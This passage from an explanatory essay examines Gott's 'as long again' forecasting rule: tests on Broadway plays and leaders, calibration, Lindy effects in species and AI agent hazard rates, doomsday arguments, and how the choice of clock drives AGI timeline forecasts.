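Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays that were running on and off Broadway the day his *Nature* paper appeared in 1993, calculating a 95% interval for each play's remaining run. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their intervals. He also tested it on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, and 94% of their remaining times in office fell within the intervals, assuming that none of the few still in power would stay past the age of 100.

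These results are good, but they give little support to forecasts about a thing of known age. Gott chose both samples without regard to age, and Caves argues that the rule holds for such samples whatever the distribution of lifespans. The tests do confirm that the date was ordinary for plays and governments.

The intervals are also so wide that their upper limits rarely matter. A play that had been running for a year would fit the prediction if it closed between 9 days and 39 years later. A leader with two years in office would have to stay another 78 to exceed the limit. Only newcomers can realistically exceed it. A play that opened a week ago needs to run for just nine more months.

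A wide interval can also hide doubtful probabilities within it, as it did in Gott's forecast of his own lifespan. In 1996 Gott gave the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917, a 95% chance of winning it at some time between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, so the forecast was right. But Caves calculates that the rule had given them only a 10% chance of winning by then, compared with 26% if every major-league club had the same chance each year. One title cannot show which figure was better, but it does show that a forecaster risks little with an interval that long.

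A stricter test would group the plays by age and check whether half the plays in each group went on to double their age. By Olum's figures for Broadway, somewhat more than half of established shows would do so.

### Calibration and accuracy

The tests measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often predictions come true. A method can be well calibrated over a whole sample and still predict individual cases very poorly.

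Suppose everyone dies at exactly 80, and a forecaster meets people at random times in their lives and guesses that each will live for as many more years as they have already lived. The guess is too low for everyone under 40 and too high for everyone over 40. People spend half their lives on each side of 40, so the forecaster errs equally often in each direction. But the forecaster tells a 70-year-old to expect 70 more years instead of 10, and a newborn to expect almost none instead of 80. The forecaster's average error is 40 years, while one who knew that everyone dies at 80 would make no errors.

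Ord shows that the same balance holds for every distribution of lifespans. A better estimate is the true median remaining lifespan, which is the time until half of those who reach the present age have died. It also errs equally often in each direction, and it has the smallest possible average error in years. The two estimates agree at every age only when lifespans follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

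Ord concludes that "as long again" is a good starting estimate when information is scarce, and that it always remains well calibrated. But it is well calibrated only across all ages together. In the example, a forecaster who gives every 70-year-old an even chance of reaching 140 is wrong about all of them. Caves exposed the same problem with his bet on old dogs, and good calibration on average does not solve it for a forecaster who knows the age.

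### Which things show the effect

Human lifespans do not show the Lindy effect after infancy, because the hazard rate in later life rises exponentially. Life tables also draw on millions of deaths, so one more person reaching a certain age hardly changes the estimated hazard.

Many insects, rodents, frogs and grasses produce large numbers of offspring, most of which die early, and their hazard rate falls over much of their lives. Ord points out that these organisms show the Lindy effect, at least until ageing raises their hazard rate. They are as perishable as people are, so Taleb's division between perishable and non-perishable things does not explain the effect.

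Extinction follows a different pattern. In *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems*, Žliobaitė (2024) tested Van Valen's law of age-independent extinction, which Sober had used against Gott, by plotting the share of fossil mammal genera that survived to each age. A straight line on this plot means a constant hazard rate if only the vertical axis is logarithmic, a Pareto distribution if both axes are, and a rising hazard rate if neither is.

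The constant rate fitted best for the even-toed hoofed mammals, which include antelopes, pigs and hippos. This implies that an old genus of antelopes has no better prospects than a young one. Most other orders of mammals gave the same result. Comparing how straight three lines are is a fairly rough test. The points on each line are also not independent of one another, but Žliobaitė argues that this affects all three fits similarly.

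A mixture of groups can show a Lindy effect even if none of the groups does on its own. A single radioactive isotope shows no Lindy effect, but a mixture of isotopes does, because the less stable ones decay first. Mixing groups of animals with different constant extinction rates would have the same result. Taleb says that the effect applies both to cars in general and to each type of car, but it could apply to cars in general without applying to each type.

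The same problem has arisen in research on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The research organisation METR records how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a person needs. Ord had earlier suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. He dropped this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis found a falling hazard rate for every model. He compared this decline to the Lindy effect. The analysis fitted a curve whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. The parameter was about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people.

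Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve cannot support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if each task had its own constant hazard rate, averaging over the tasks would produce a curve that seems to show a falling hazard rate, as it does for mixed isotopes. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard rate is constant at k, the chance that two independent runs of length t both succeed is e^(−kt) × e^(−kt), or e^(−2kt), which is also the chance that a single run of length 2t succeeds. The two chances remain equal after averaging over tasks with different rates. If the hazard rate falls during a task, a single run must be longer than 2t to have the same chance of success as the two runs, and if the rate rises, it must be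 shorter than 2t.

In METR's data, no model's 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side. In the older of two data releases, the intervals from runs in different batches all lay on the rising side for the five most capable models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's method assumes that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that a longer task is like a shorter one continued for more time. The data cannot confirm either assumption, and tasks that take people twice as long may simply be more than twice as hard for an agent. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

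## Forecasts of human extinction and of advanced AI, 1993 to 2026

Gott's 1993 paper was mainly about the future of the human species. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the rule gives a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Gott points out that the implied total duration, between 205,000 and 8 million years, fits the durations of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals 300,000, and the average mammal species 2 million. This is weak support, because a range this wide would include most plausible durations. But the rule gives humanity a 50% chance of dying out in the next 200,000 years, while a species with a constant hazard rate and a mean duration of 2 million years has a chance of about 10%.

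One objection is that the present is a special time, since people have just invented space travel, genetic engineering and computers, which might let our descendants last a billion years. Gott replies that almost everyone in such a long history would be born after those inventions, so a reader who believes in that future should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" Gott bases this reply on a count of people, but he bases his forecast of 5,100 to 7.8 million years on a count of years.

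### Years or births

When the population changes, counting by years and counting by births give different answers. Gott says that a person is likely to live in a populous century, because most people are born in such centuries. This means a person is more likely to live in some years of human history than in others. *The Doomsday Argument* therefore replaces the calendar with a "population clock" that advances by one unit at each birth. If each of us should reason as though picked at random from all the humans who will ever live, every position on this clock is equally likely.

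To compare the clocks, we can write Gott's rule in another form. If n units have passed, the chance that the thing ends within the next m is

m/(n + m).

If we measure humanity's past in years, the chance of extinction within a century is 100/(200,000 + 100), or about 0.05%. For a calculation based on births, Bostrom assumes 60 billion so far and a steady population of 12 billion people who live for 80 years. This gives 150 million births a year, or 15 billion a century, so the chance is 15/(60 + 15), or 20%. With 117 billion births so far and 130 million more each year, the chance is 10%. Both results are at least 200 times the estimate based on years.

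The 95% interval moves just as far. It runs from 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births, or about 10 to 15,600 years at 150 million births a year. If people had fewer children, the forecast in years would lengthen, even if no threat to the species had gone away. Bostrom notes that a drastic fall in population would make survival for millions of years compatible with the argument.

Bostrom has the better case about which clock to use if the argument starts from a randomly chosen person. But he does not accept Gott's forecast on either clock, because the rule ignores the many things we know about the dangers humanity faces.

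### The Carter–Leslie argument

A different doomsday argument does take that knowledge into account. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. It starts from whatever probabilities a person already gives to different total numbers of humans, then updates them on that person's birth rank, meaning their place in the order of all human births.

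In Bostrom's example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Someone who has studied the risks gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. The likelihood of having a particular birth rank, such as 60 billionth, is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The first likelihood is a thousand times the second, so the odds of the smaller total rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, or a probability of about 98%.

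If a more confident person began by giving the smaller total a probability of 0.01%, the same update would raise it to about 9%. Leslie's argument therefore shifts everyone towards earlier extinction, but people with different priors can still disagree, while Gott's rule gives everyone the same number. (The two agree if a person's prior for the total number of births, N, is proportional to 1/N.) Leslie did not think the result justified despair. He hoped that people who accepted it would work harder on dangers such as nuclear weapons and asteroids, which would change the prior.

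The missing factor of T also applies here. A universe with more people offers more chances of being someone, and Olum argues that this favours the larger total by a thousand to one, which exactly cancels the effect of birth rank and returns the probability to 5%. Defenders of the doomsday argument can answer that nobody could have observed humanity from outside its own lifetime, so humanity may fall under Bostrom's exception. This dispute is about how to reason from one's own existence, and no data on extinction could settle it. Bostrom thinks most published refutations of the Carter–Leslie argument fail, although he also thinks the argument itself ultimately fails.

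Caves rejects the whole approach, arguing that a species survives if it can adapt to changes in its climate and in the other species around it. Technology could make human extinction more likely, by changing the environment too fast for people to adapt, or less likely, by letting them control the environment or leave the Earth. Caves concludes that human survival probably depends on "what we do now and in the future".

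This is a serious problem for Gott's forecast, because the calendar version gave practically the same chance of extinction within a century in 1900 as in 1962, even though two governments could have started a nuclear war in 1962 but not in 1900. It is less of a problem for Leslie, who can include nuclear weapons in the prior. But in Bostrom's example, Leslie's shift is so large that it affects the result more than the study of the risks that produced the 5% estimate.

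### The age of AI research

Gott's rule can also forecast when a search will succeed, if the search ends at that point. Research on artificial intelligence has continued since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and one of its main aims has always been artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person.

If the research is 70 years old in 2026, the rule gives a chance of 10/(70 + 10), or 12.5%, that AGI arrives within ten years. Laplace's rule of succession, with 70 yearly trials that all failed, gives 12.3%. But someone could also count from 2012, the usual date for the beginning of the deep learning revolution, when large neural networks became the dominant approach in the field. The research is then 14 years old, and the chance is 10/(14 + 10), or about 42%.

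The end of the search for AGI is as debatable as its beginning. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing models already count as AGI, which would mean the search is over.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful forecast of this type. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that AGI had not yet arrived. After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule would give this person a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

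Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule's early predictions were too high. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. A forecast that starts so high is still too high after 64 failures. The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial. With two-year trials the chance of success in the first decade is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%.

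His solution is to choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N, by looking at other technologies. In the version he uses most, the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over m further years and subtracting from 1 gives the chance of success within that time:

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Setting N to 1 gives Gott's rule, which would have assigned a probability of 1 to success in the first year. Davidson's objection is therefore similar to Olum's test, which is to consider what a forecaster would have predicted on the day something began.

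Davidson considered how often scientific fields manage to build the ambitious things they attempt, and how rarely an invention transforms work and society. He chose an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central value. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is then 16/379, or about 4%. The age of the field has little effect on this result, since 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it soon. Anyone who put the chance by 2036 well below 5% must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

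### Researchers and computing power as clocks

Calendar years have the same weakness for AI as for humanity, because far more people work on AI in some years than in others. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. He chose percentages because nobody knew even roughly how much effort AGI would take. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years up to 2036 contained a disproportionate number of trials. The central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when trials were based on research time, and to 15% when they were based on computing power.

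Davidson had a similar difficulty with the starting date. If the search for AGI began in antiquity, when people first tried to automate some of their work, a constant yearly chance would make AGI as likely in a year in Roman times as in a modern one. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that he corrected for this by weighting each year by the world's population or its economic growth. Bostrom counted births for a very similar reason.

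For his final estimate, Davidson combined the three clocks, put a 15% weight on a start in 2000, and assumed an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, while other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. He stressed that these choices were highly subjective. The forecast did not account for how close AI was to AGI or how fast it was approaching. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were still far less capable than people.

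Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, applied Gott's rule to AI research, which he dated from 1951. The field was 67 years old when he made the calculation in 2018, so the rule gave an even chance of AI by 2085. He then argued that the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold. If that makes them ten times as likely to find the right idea, the wait shrinks from 67 years to about 7, which moves the date to 2025.

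Dividing by ten is crude, but Turchin also gives a better version of the argument, which treats the observer as a random member of a growing group. Suppose the number of people who have ever thought about AI timing doubles every ten years. A random member has an even chance of being in the second half of everyone who will think about it before AI arrives. There is therefore an even chance that AI arrives before the total doubles again, which is within ten years. If the number doubles every five years, there is an even chance that AI arrives within five. Turchin calls this kind of reasoning speculative, and admits that extra researchers bring diminishing returns because nobody can read all the papers or test all the ideas.

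A common reply is that such arguments prove too much, because they give about the same answer for any search that began in the mid-twentieth century. For example, astronomers have listened for radio signals from alien civilisations since 1960, so Gott's rule gives them a 13% chance of hearing one by 2036, slightly higher than the 12.5% for AGI. A defender could say that two searches of similar age should get similar forecasts if we know nothing else about them, but we also know that AI research has made a great deal of progress while astronomers have found no confirmed signal.

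The choice of clock does most of the work in all these forecasts, as the following figures show. They apply each formula from 2026.

| Clock | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's yearly formula, N = 300, from 1956 | 2.6% | 2395 |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials from 1956 | 12.3% | 2097 |
| Gott's rule, years from 1956 | 12.5% | 2096 |
| Gott's rule, years from 2012 | 42% | 2040 |
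| Gott's rule, people, doubling every ten years | 50% | 2036 |
| Gott's rule, people, doubling every five years | 75% | 2031 |

### Evidence of progress

When Gott's rule counts calendar years from a fixed start, its forecast depends only on the date. With a 1956 start, the rule gave a 14.3% chance of AGI within ten years as of 2016. By 2026 the chance had fallen to 12.5%, and it would have done so even if AI research had made no progress. People who followed the field instead came to expect AGI sooner. Ord reports in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 over five years.

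Bayes's theorem shows how to weigh such evidence. The rule's 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years is odds of 1 to 7. As an illustration, the past decade's progress might be five times as likely if AGI is that close as if it is further off. The odds would then become 5 to 7, or about 42%. The rule also gives 42% with a clock that starts in 2012. The match comes from the choice of five, but the later start can hide a similar adjustment. People choose 2012 because they know how well deep learning went on to do, so the starting date already builds evidence of progress into the forecast.

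Using the evidence openly is better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because METR's measure of the length of coding tasks AI can complete seemed to be doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts slightly earlier again after adding data on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

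Evidence can also count against a forecast. In 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with very rapid AI progress over the following two years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data suggested about 75%.

These methods also have weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues admit that nobody knows what task length would correspond to fully automated coding, and that people disagree about whether the trend will speed up, which can change the predicted date enormously. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts, and Todd himself, had underestimated progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world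 events, did worse than the experts. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. But Todd could find these errors because the forecasters had stated how much progress they expected. Gott's rule doesn't predict progress, so nobody can check it this way before AGI arrives.

### Broad timelines

Ord thinks the evidence matters but cannot determine a date. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

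He gives two reasons for such a broad forecast. First, well-informed people from different fields disagree widely, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Second, many of these people are very uncertain. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI early, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will come by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

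Ord's forecast looks surprisingly like Gott's rule with a clock that starts in 2012, which gives a median of 2040 and an 80% interval of about 1.6 to 126 years. A 1956 start gives an interval of about 8 to 630 years. The similarity doesn't support the rule, because Ord reached his figures by weighing expert opinion, and without his forecast there would be little reason to prefer one starting date to the other. Even Ege Erdil, Ord's example of someone with long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work, half a century before the 1956 clock's median for AGI.

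A broad forecast means people have to plan for both early and late arrival. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He wants governments to do more to prepare for that case, but also notes that a project that takes five years to produce results, such as a book, keeps about 80% of its expected value.

An age-based prior is useful to someone who has not looked at the evidence, or who doubts that anyone can interpret it. It leaves a substantial chance of a long wait, which is easy to forget during rapid progress. Davidson's version also implies that a few decades of failure should only slightly lower expectations for a hard problem. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for this sort of ignorance. According to *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they wanted to predict when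 people would have a clear idea of how far away AGI was, rather than when it would arrive. By Ord's account, people do not have a clear idea yet.
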